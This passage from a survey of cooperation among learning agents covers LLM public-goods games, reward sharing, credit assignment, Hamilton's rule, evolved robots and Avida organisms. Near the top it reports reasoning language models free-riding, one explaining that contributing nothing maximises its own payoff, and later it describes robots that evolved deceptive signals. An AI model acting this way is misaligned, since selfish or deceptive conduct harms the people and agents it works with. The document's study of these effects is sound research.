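| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
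| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less on average than every traditional model. Some of o1-mini's explanations refer directly to the incentive to free-ride. In the group without sanctions, one agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

The average contribution from o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, although the high-effort result comes from a single run. The results therefore don't show that more reasoning always reduces cooperation. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so its training methods may have contributed to the difference between reasoning and traditional models. But OpenAI's traditional models never free-rode, which suggests that the developer was not the only cause.

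The prompts did not tell the agents whether to maximise their own tokens or the group's. A model that free-rode may therefore have understood the incentives and assumed it should pursue its own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B also mentioned its own payoff when it contributed all 20 tokens, but expected a large contribution to influence how others treated it.

In a later and much larger comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that a model's developer mattered more for cooperation than its reasoning ability. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. These results come from a different game, but they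 are strong evidence against a general rule that more advanced models cooperate less.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in several games, including a public-goods game, and found more cooperation between models with similar internal representations. Tests in which every agent runs on the same model may therefore overestimate how much that model would contribute in a mixed group.

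## Rules that pass one agent's reward to others

A designer can leave an apple rival and change only who gets the reward for it. Under reward sharing, each of two agents receives

(1 − s) × its own reward + s × the other agent's reward

When s is 0, each agent keeps all of its own reward. When s is 1/2, both receive the average of the two rewards, so the same outcome is always best for both.

### How much sharing ends the fight

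In the earlier example, two agents could each grab for one apple worth V = 4 or hold back, and grabbing reduced an agent's reward by c = 1. Sharing makes no difference if both make the same choice, because they then earn the same on average. If only one grabs, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing, so after sharing the grabber has 3(1 − s) and the other has 3s.

| Share s | Other holds back: grab | Other holds back: hold back | Other grabs: grab | Other grabs: hold back |
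|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Greed and fear both equal 1 − 3s. Whatever the other agent does, an agent does equally well whether or not it holds back when s = 1/3, and does better by holding back when the share is larger.

For other values of V and c, the threshold is (V/2 − c)/(V − c). If the apple is worth 10 instead of 4, the agents have to share 4/9 of their rewards, because the reward lost by grabbing is smaller relative to the apple's value. Multiplying V and c by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

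Sharing is less effective when the problem is coordination. In the heavy crate example, an agent should go to the crate if the probability that its partner will come is above 1/4. Sharing lowers this threshold to (1 − s)/4, which is 1/8 when s is 1/2. The agents then have identical interests, but an agent still does better working alone if the probability that its partner will come is below 1/8.

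In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated the smallest share of reward that players must pass to each other to resolve the dilemma in several standard games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3, each must pass on a quarter of its reward. In a three-player version where each cooperator's gift of 3 is split between the other two, each must pass on two fifths.

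It also matters who receives the transfers. Suppose the three players stand in a circle and each can help only the next one. The threshold is still two fifths if each player divides the reward it gives up equally between the other two, but it falls to a quarter if each gives only to the player that can help it.

### Thresholds for learning agents

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated thresholds for groups of seven reinforcement learners. They first trained the agents without sharing, so the agents started with selfish habits. They then raised the share in steps and looked for the smallest one at which the group did about as well as it ever did.

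In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent gave away 67% of what it earned, and 540 when it gave away 71%. In Clean Up, the threshold was about 75%. Each agent divides the share it gives away among six others, so even at 71% it gains two and a half times as much from picking an apple itself as it does when a particular other agent picks one.

Sharing also made it worthwhile to specialise. In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards.

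In a third game, where agents eat mushrooms that reward different members of the group, sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total reward. The researchers found that this game wasn't a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating the kind that rewards everyone.

When Willis and colleagues trained new groups in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, groups that shared rewards at the threshold level did better than those in which all seven agents received the same team reward. They suggest that agents learn more easily when their own actions still visibly affect their rewards.

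### Whose action earned the reward?

Credit assignment means working out which action produced a reward. It is hard even for a single agent, because the reward may come long after the action. With a team reward, an agent also has to work out whether the reward came from its own action or another agent's.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives an example in which agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B collects a different one. The whole team receives a reward of 1, so agent A may learn that walking away was a good idea.

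This gets worse in larger groups. Suppose ten agents each have an even chance of picking an apple at every step, and each receives the team's total. One agent's apple adds 1 to that total, but the number picked by the other nine has a standard deviation of 1.5. The agent would have to try each option, picking and not picking, about 18 times before the difference in its average reward was twice the standard error. With 100 agents, it would need about 198 tries of each. An agent that received only its own reward could tell the difference after one try of each.

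A team reward can also discourage an agent from trying. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). In their example, two soccer players are both rewarded for every goal. If one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Du and colleagues add that partial observability makes credit assignment harder, because an agent can't reliably see what its teammates did.

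One solution is to increase sharing gradually. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played a video game between two teams of five. Each player received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average, and the researchers called τ "team spirit". At the very start of training, players learned fastest with no sharing, but players with τ set to 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. The researchers expected full sharing to work best later, since only the team can win, and they eventually raised τ to 1. They compared values of τ only in early training, so they did not test this expectation.

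Another solution is to estimate each agent's contribution. Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to split the team's expected reward into one part per agent. In two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than giving independent learners the team reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates contributions more directly in teams of language models, by comparing the team's result with the result it would have had without a particular agent.

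With the single apple, this comparison clearly favors holding back. If both agents hold back, they earn 4 in total, and either one alone would also have earned 4, so each contributes 0. An agent that grabs the apple contributes −1 whatever the other does, because grabbing wastes 1 and someone would have eaten the apple anyway.

Finding out what would have happened without the agent is difficult, and Sunehag and colleagues note that it can require more knowledge of the system than a designer has. Giving every agent equal credit avoids this problem, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that a decisive message then gets no more credit than a routine one.

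### Hamilton's rule

Evolution can produce much the same incentives without a designer who divides up the rewards. An animal that helps a relative may leave fewer offspring itself, but the relative is likely to carry the same genes and pass them on. Hamilton's rule says that natural selection favours helping when

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness, which is 1 for clones and 0 for individuals no more alike than average.

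Whatever the other agent does, an agent that holds back from the apple loses 1 and the other gains 2, so r must again be above 1/2 for the agent to hold back. An agent that counts its own reward fully and the other's at half weight makes the same choices as one with s = 1/3.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave 64 reinforcement learners different artificial genomes of six genes each. When two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, each received its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents similar enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule and to defect against the rest. Without the added payoff, they all defected.

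These agents could tell their opponents apart. In a second experiment, agents without this ability still cooperated more when they mostly met agents with the same genome. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes defining relatedness by the agents' tasks or goals instead of their genes.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule by evolving simulated robots. Each group had eight robots and eight food items to push to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward, worth c, or give it up so that the other seven divided a reward worth b. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections in a small neural network that controlled its movement and its decision to share.

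The researchers varied relatedness by putting different numbers of clones in each group. Eight clones gave a relatedness of 1, for example, and seven clones with one unrelated robot gave about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and evolved 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations. Every population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations.

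Sharing evolved whenever relatedness was greater than c/b. When relatedness was smaller, robots rarely shared. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither choice, and populations drifted to very different levels of sharing that averaged about half. Unrelated robots hardly ever shared, even when an item was worth 100 times as much to the others.

The robots could not recognise their clones, so sharing didn't require them to know whom they were helping. Hamilton's rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, which his original derivation did not allow for.

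However, the researchers made the costs and benefits additive, so a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared. Many forms of cooperation don't work this way. For example, a wolf that waits for its partner gains only if the partner comes. The experiment is strong evidence for the rule when benefits add up, but it doesn't test cases like this.

### Selecting colonies or individuals

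Relatedness can give an individual a stake in others' success, and so can selecting whole groups. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) compared the two. The setup was similar to that of the robots that hid their food, and only eight of the ten robots in a colony could fit at the food source. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The next generation came from either the best 200 robots or all the robots in the best fifth of the colonies.

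| Robots in each colony | What the researchers selected | Signals that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Honest |
| Clones | Individuals | Honest |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Honest |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Deceptive |

Robots could signal honestly by lighting up near the food or near the poison, as long as the others responded correctly. Of the 20 populations of clones selected by colony, 12 evolved to signal food and eight to signal poison. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197 for signalling poison. But none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have broken communication.

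Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up far from the food. Their colonies did worse than similar colonies without lights, but in 17 of 20 populations the robots were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved first, as it did among the robots that hid their food, and that robots later evolved to exploit it.

The food source had the same limited room in all four cases, and only the effect of losing a place changed. A clone that loses its place to another clone doesn't reduce its genome's chances of selection, and colony selection depends on the colony's average score. An unrelated robot selected as an individual has a lower chance of selection when it loses its place.

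Selecting colonies has a disadvantage similar to that of a team reward. When the researchers disabled the lights, unrelated robots selected by colony foraged worst, probably because a poor forager could pass on its genome if it had good companions. Clones selected by colony foraged best, and they avoid this problem because every robot in the colony has the same genome.

### Incentives that survive a change in rewards

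Agents can also reward or penalise one another while they learn. One existing method uses tokens of a fixed size x. If only one agent cooperates, its payoff rises by x and the defector's falls by x. If both cooperate, each gains 2x. For the single apple, x must be at least 1 to remove both greed and fear. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, a token of 1 is too small, although the dilemma is otherwise the same.

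*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* proposes DRIVE, which bases incentives on the differences between agents' rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned. Each neighbour replies with the gap between that reward and its own recent average reward, and both adjust their rewards by the gap. If one player in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma keeps exploiting the other, these adjustments eventually swap their payoffs. In the apple example, the agent that grabs ends up with 0 and the one that holds back gets 3, as with reward sharing at s = 1.

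The researchers tested DRIVE in games with two, four and twelve agents while the rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training. Cooperation held steady in most cases and dipped briefly when fluctuating rewards came close to zero. The fixed-token method usually failed, and sometimes did worse than learners with no incentives. But when rewards didn't change, it produced slightly more cooperation than DRIVE in the twelve-agent version of the commons game.

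DRIVE depends on agents reporting honestly, and agents with a reason to defect may also have a reason to lie. An agent that sends a false reply can impose an undeserved penalty on another. If every agent stops taking part, the incentives disappear.

A designer can also build agents whose incentives can be adjusted after training. O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021), in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did this in a simplified version of Wolfpack. They gave each wolf separate rewards for catching prey alone and as a team, and trained it with many different weights on the two. Raising the weight on team captures then made the wolves hunt together more often, without further training. This worked even in groups of three, although the wolves had trained only in pairs.

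The resulting payoff matrix showed neither greed nor fear, so these wolves weren't in a social dilemma. But O'Callaghan and Mannion scored cooperative wolves by their team captures and competitive wolves by their lone captures, so the matrix can't show whether a wolf gave up anything by cooperating.

### Letting a planner divide the pool

A designer can train a planner to decide who gets what, instead of fixing a share in advance. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues tested this with groups of four people in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). In each round, a planner handed out money from a common pool that started at 200. Each player could keep the money or return some of it. Returned money grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200.

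If the planner hands out the whole pool equally every round, a player who returns 1 adds 1.4 to the pool but gets back only 0.35 in the next round. The pool shrinks unless players return at least 71% of what they receive.

Giving players money in proportion to what they returned last time gives them a better reason to contribute. But a player who returns nothing then receives nothing, and so has nothing to return later. The researchers compared both rules, an even mixture of the two and a planner trained by reinforcement learning, with 40 groups each:

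| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four players still receiving money |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% |

The learned planner gave out less when the pool was low. It often excluded players who returned too little, but usually let them back in quickly. Players took home about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner. It performed about as well and was more popular.

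These players were people, and the planner had trained on neural networks that imitated people, so its rule might not suit other agents. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Qin, Zou and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern among simulated agents that share overlapping pools with their neighbours. Equal division almost eliminated cooperation. Proportional division kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, partly because agents that became too poor could no longer contribute. A learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and cut the Gini coefficient to about 0.3.

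A planner of this kind doesn't need to change what agents want. A selfish player returns money because doing so affects what it will receive later. But someone must have the power to divide the pool, and the agents must accept that.

### Does shared reward count as cooperation?

One answer is that reward sharing removes the need for cooperation, because the designer has solved the dilemma before the agents start to play. An agent with s above 1/3 holds back from the apple because this increases its own reward, and at s = 1/2 the two agents no longer have separate interests. Rosseau and colleagues say that a Prisoner's Dilemma between close enough relatives becomes a "harmony game", where the only Nash equilibrium is for both to cooperate.

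The other answer comes from biology, where West and Griffin's definition counts helping as cooperation if selection favours it at least partly because it benefits someone else. Robots that share food with their clones meet this definition, and so do learners that leave an apple alone because training rewards them for the other agent's gain.

Reward sharing can reasonably be called cooperation or not, but the case for calling it cooperation is stronger when agents with separate interests choose to share. Willis and colleagues propose that agents sign binding contracts to transfer part of their future rewards, which can benefit even the agent that gives up reward. Suppose that, without a contract, two agents would both grab for an apple and earn 1 each. If the first agent promises 60% of its reward to the second and receives no promise in return, the second does better to hold back. The first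 then grabs the apple, earns 3, hands over 1.8 and keeps 1.2.

A contract also protects an agent from exploitation, while built-in concern for others does not. Suppose training credits an agent with 40% of its rival's reward, but the rival never hands anything over. The agent will hold back even if the rival always grabs, and it will end up with nothing. If both had signed a contract to transfer 40% of their rewards to each other, the agent would receive 1.2 of the rival's reward of 3.

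## Worlds where resources decide how many agents survive

In most of the experiments described so far, the designer chose the number of agents. In many artificial-life worlds, which simulate populations that breed and die, agents need food to reproduce, so their number depends on the food supply. A world with more food therefore tends to hold more agents, but each agent may be no better fed.

### Food per agent and food in total

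Suppose an agent needs 2 units of food a day. With more than that, agents breed faster than they die, and with less, they die faster than they breed. If 100 units arrive each day, the population settles at 50. The table shows what happens if the supply doubles:

| Time | Food per day | Agents | Food per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Just after the supply doubles | 200 | 50 | 4 |
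| After the population has grown | 200 | 100 | 2 |

The total supply has permanently doubled, but the supply per agent stays higher only until the population catches up. That share would stay at 4 if something else, such as a lack of space, kept the population at 50. "Abundant resources" can therefore mean either well-fed agents or many hungry ones.

Requejo and Camacho (2012), in *Coexistence of Cooperators and Defectors in Well Mixed Populations*, simulated agents that split in two once they had stored enough food. Defectors used some of their own food to steal from others, and cooperators never stole. With unlimited food, defectors would take over. With limited food, cooperators have little left for defectors to steal when there are too many defectors. If a theft uses 3 units of food and the average victim carries only 3, the defector gains nothing on average.

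In many settings, the population settled at a stable mix of cooperators and defectors. The food supply determined the number of agents but did not affect the final mix. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) describes a simulation in which the supply suddenly fell to a fifth of its previous level. The share of cooperators rose only briefly, while the population was shrinking.

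In *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, Requejo and Camacho (2013) then kept the population constant and varied the food supply per agent. Each agent held either one unit of food or none. A defector needed a unit to attack, and lost it with probability q. When q was 0.5, cooperators survived only if food was so scarce that a defector could attack more than about 7.6 times in the time it took an agent to receive one unit. The threshold is roughly 1/q³, so it falls to about 2 when q is 0.8.

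Scarcity has the opposite effect in Gathering, where firing the beam takes only one time step. Here, by contrast, agents need food to attack, and when food is scarce few defectors have any, partly because they also rob one another. However, the "cooperators" in both models don't help anyone, so the results explain how peaceful agents survive but not why agents help others.

### Programs that compete for space

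Avida is a widely used platform for evolving digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) describes each organism as a list of instructions that runs on its own simulated processor. Some instructions copy the list, with occasional errors, and the copy goes into a neighbouring place and overwrites any organism already there. In a full world, every birth therefore kills another organism, even though no organism has an instruction for attacking.

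An organism in Avida can speed up its processor by performing a task, such as a logical operation on two numbers. An organism with a metabolic rate of 10 carries out instructions twice as fast as one with a rate of 5, so it usually leaves more copies. Because the number of places is fixed, extra food mostly makes organisms copy themselves faster rather than increasing the population.

In early experiments with digital organisms, a task earned the same reward however many organisms performed it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, used a different rule, which they credit to a 2002 paper by Cooper and Ofria. Each task drew on its own resource, and an organism that performed the task left less of that resource for the others. An organism could therefore gain by performing a task that few others performed.

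### Specialising in different resources

Chow and colleagues gave populations of 3,000 organisms nine resources, each tied to a different logic task. The organisms were thoroughly mixed and had no predators. All nine resources flowed in at the same rate. The researchers varied this rate over six orders of magnitude and did 25 runs at each level. They counted each cluster of closely related organisms as a species.

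The number of species was highest at intermediate rates, where up to six evolved from a single ancestor. At the lowest and highest rates, no lasting split into separate species occurred. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 30 organisms all use resource A, and resource B is untouched. Performing either task uses up the equivalent of 0.5 units per step, and an organism can use at most 2 units:

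| Inflow of each resource per step | Each organism gets from A | The first to switch to B gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | Neither task is worth performing |
| 24 | 0.8 | 2 | Organisms switch until 15 use each resource |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | Switching gains nothing |

In the middle case, each organism ends up with 1.6 units instead of 0.8. When resources are very abundant, success depends on copying quickly, so organisms that perform only the simplest tasks take over.

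Specialisation is an alternative to both fighting and cooperating. An organism that switches to B leaves more of A for the others, but selection favours the switch because it benefits the organism itself. Organisms still compete, since each shares its resource with 14 others.

The species did not always divide the resources cleanly. In one community of six, one species used a single resource while another used five, but each took the largest share of at least one. The researchers also showed that each species could spread when it was rare, which helps explain why none took over.

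When rewards don't shrink with use, organisms will crowd into the task with the highest reward unless something else prevents it. Goldsby and colleagues offered five tasks that multiplied an organism's speed by fixed factors of two to four, and each organism could earn only one of these rewards. Without competition between groups, groups performed an average of 0.77 different tasks. When the researchers also copied the groups that performed the widest variety of tasks, the average rose to 4.51. This division of labour benefited the group, whereas Chow and colleagues' organisms diversified without any selection between groups.

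### When helping uses up food

Connelly (2012), in *Ecological Effects on the Evolution of Cooperative Behaviors*, used Avida to test whether abundance makes organisms more likely to help. One task released a unit of a protective substance, which spread to neighbouring places and gradually decayed. Performing it earned an organism no extra processing speed.

At every time step after the first 1,000, the program chose a random spot and checked the 121 places around it. If they held an average of less than 3 units of the substance, every organism there died. This task and the tasks that earned a reward each used up a unit of food. Connelly compared 27 levels of supply, from 2 to 90 units per place, in worlds with room for 10,000 organisms.

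Cooperation was rare when food was scarce and rose sharply at about 20 units per place. Above that level, roughly 40% to 55% of organisms were cooperators, and 70% to 80% of the places checked escaped destruction. Adding still more food made little difference.

Connelly explains the threshold by arguing that abundance reduced what an organism lost by helping, until helping satisfied Hamilton's rule. This doesn't explain why about half the organisms remained cheaters. Cheaters grew faster than cooperators and invaded the cooperators' patches, until the protection there decayed and the cheaters died. Cooperators then moved back into the empty space. Connelly also counted any organism that performed the task even once as a cooperator, so the percentages don't show how much each one contributed.

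Experiments with bacteria give mixed support. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) found that both cooperative traits they studied became more common as food increased, because cooperating became less of a disadvantage. But *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that in another species, a history of scarce food often made cheaters less successful and sometimes prevented cheating altogether.

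Abundance helps cooperators in Connelly's results, but scarcity helps them in Requejo and Camacho's. The results differ because Connelly's organisms needed food to help others, while Requejo and Camacho's agents needed it to steal.

### Food in one place

Population growth can cancel out an increase in food per agent, but the amount of food in each place still affects how many agents can live there together. In *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, Turchin and Burtsev (2006) gave agents simple senses and actions and let evolution connect the two. The world was a 30-by-30 grid where food was limited but any number of agents could share a cell, according to *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), a post about the study on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb.

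When agents couldn't recognise their relatives, three strategies evolved. Hawks attacked and stole food, doves fled, and "bourgeois" agents stayed in one cell and attacked intruders. The bourgeois strategy appeared only when a cell produced enough food to support an agent that stayed there.

In another version, each agent inherited a visible marker from its parent, and three cooperative strategies evolved:

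| Strategy | Response to agents with similar markers | Response to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative dove | Leaves the cell to avoid competing for food | Ignores them |
| Raven | Leaves the cell to avoid competing for food | Attacks |
| Starling | Stays and shares the cell | Attacks as a group |

Starlings evolved only where one cell could feed several agents. Ravens could evolve in poorer worlds because they spread out. Doubling the food in each cell might make the starling strategy possible, but doubling the number of cells would not, even though it would also double the total food.

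Agents that lived together could cooperate and fight at the same time. Starlings defended their food together, but only against outsiders, so measuring aggression alone would not reveal their cooperation.

### Foragers without resets

The agents in the commons game got a fresh supply of apples at the start of every episode. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) ran a similar world for a million steps without resetting the food or the population. New food grew mainly next to existing food, at different rates in different regions. The map had 80,000 cells and could hold up to 1,000 agents.

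Each agent had a small neural network, which its offspring inherited with mutations. Agents received no rewards. They reproduced if they kept their energy up for long enough, and died of hunger or old age. In the run that the researchers analysed in detail, food and population rose and fell in cycles. Agents multiplied when food was plentiful, then ate so much that many of them starved.

Early in this run, most of the successful agents travelled widely. After overpopulation had nearly exhausted the food, some evolved to stay in one place and wait for food to spread. The two types then coexisted, which is another form of specialisation, although both ate the same food.

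The researchers tested 50 agents from the end of the run, one at a time, in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them were less greedy when food was plentiful. When the agents could reproduce during a test, they ate more at first as newcomers appeared, then slowed down again.

Agents gave up little by showing this restraint. An agent used 0.025 units of energy per step and gained 1 unit from each item of food, so one item lasted 40 steps. It could store only 3 units, and eating while full gained it nothing. In the commons game, by contrast, every apple brings a reward, so an agent that leaves one always gives something up.

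Restraint may also have helped relatives. Offspring appeared in the same cell as their parent, so an agent that left food nearby was often leaving it for its own young. Hamon and colleagues suggest testing this in future work.

Three of the five runs collapsed, even though a little food could appear anywhere on the map. On an empty map, this would add about four items per step, enough to feed 160 agents if they could find it all. A shrinking population can relieve pressure on a resource stock, but it doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

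### Predators that must leave some prey

Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021), in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two or three learning predators that could starve but not reproduce. The prey could reproduce only when no predator was nearby. For each catch, the predators close to the captured prey split a reward of 10 equally.

In one test with at most six prey, two predators were at first too clumsy to hunt well. They then learned to catch all the prey, and later to slow down and keep about two alive. The agents in the commons game went through similar stages, but their recovery depended largely on removing one another with a beam, which the predators didn't have in this test. A likely reason the predators succeeded is that there were only two of them, so each bore a large part of the loss when the prey died out.

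The risk of starvation could stop predators from sparing prey. With only two prey at the start, the predators maintained a herd best when they could survive a long time without eating, and didn't maintain one at all when they would starve very quickly. Even a patient predator has no reason to wait if it will starve before the prey reproduce.

The researchers counted an episode as successful if between one and ten prey were alive at the end. This measure does not show whether both predators survived.

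Hunger also made it harder for predators to learn to hunt together. The prey could reach a speed of 0.08, so slower predators needed more help. Without starvation, predators with a top speed of 0.03 made 96% of their catches together, compared with 22% for those with a top speed of 0.05. But when the slower predators had only 500 steps to find their first meal, they failed in 96% of episodes, compared with 6% when they had 1,500.

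Ritz and colleagues also let predators stun each other by colliding. They expected more stunning when prey was scarce, as in Gathering, but found no significant relationship between the two. Stunning a partner reduced the number of catches, so the predators learned to avoid collisions.

### From fixed groups to changing populations

Experiments with a fixed number of agents are most informative about a population with births and deaths just after its food supply changes, before its size has adjusted. If food becomes scarce, such a population may shrink until the survivors have enough, while a fixed group may stay short of food indefinitely.

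Population size can also affect behaviour on its own. Kumawat and Bhat (2021), in *An interplay of resource availability, population size and mutation rate*, varied the food supply and the maximum population separately in Avida. At the higher of two mutation rates, some organisms evolved to send partial results to their neighbours. For example, an organism that had solved a task worth 4 could send its answer to a neighbour, which could use it to solve a task worth 8. Populations that used such signals became more common with more food, and also with a higher maximum population. In a world where extra food also increases the population, an experimenter couldn't tell these effects apart.

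Deaths can also reverse the result of competition between cooperators and cheaters. Suppose one patch has eight cooperators and two cheaters, and another has two cooperators and eight cheaters. If a cheater replaces one cooperator in each patch, cooperators fall from 50% to 40% of the total. But if the second patch then dies out for lack of cooperation, seven of the ten survivors are cooperators, so their share of the whole population has risen even though it fell within each patch.

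Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, found a related effect in engineered bacteria that needed a shared substance to survive. A population collapse caused by cheaters could help rescue cooperation. An experiment that kept group sizes constant by replacing every dead agent would miss this effect.

When agents can die, sharing can also be valuable even if it doesn't raise their average reward. Suppose an agent needs 1 unit of food each season and has an even chance of finding 3 or nothing. It finds 1.5 on average, but without savings it has a 50% chance of starving each season. If two agents have independent luck and share what they find, they starve only when both find nothing, which happens 25% of the time. Their average harvest stays the same, so sharing would appear to make no difference if the number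 of agents were fixed and only total reward were measured.

In the simulation in *Environmental stochasticity, resource heterogeneity, and the evolution of cooperation*, agents that stored and shared food did best where rainfall was unpredictable and food grew in widely spaced patches. Uncooperative agents quickly used up the food around them, and many died on the way to the next patch.
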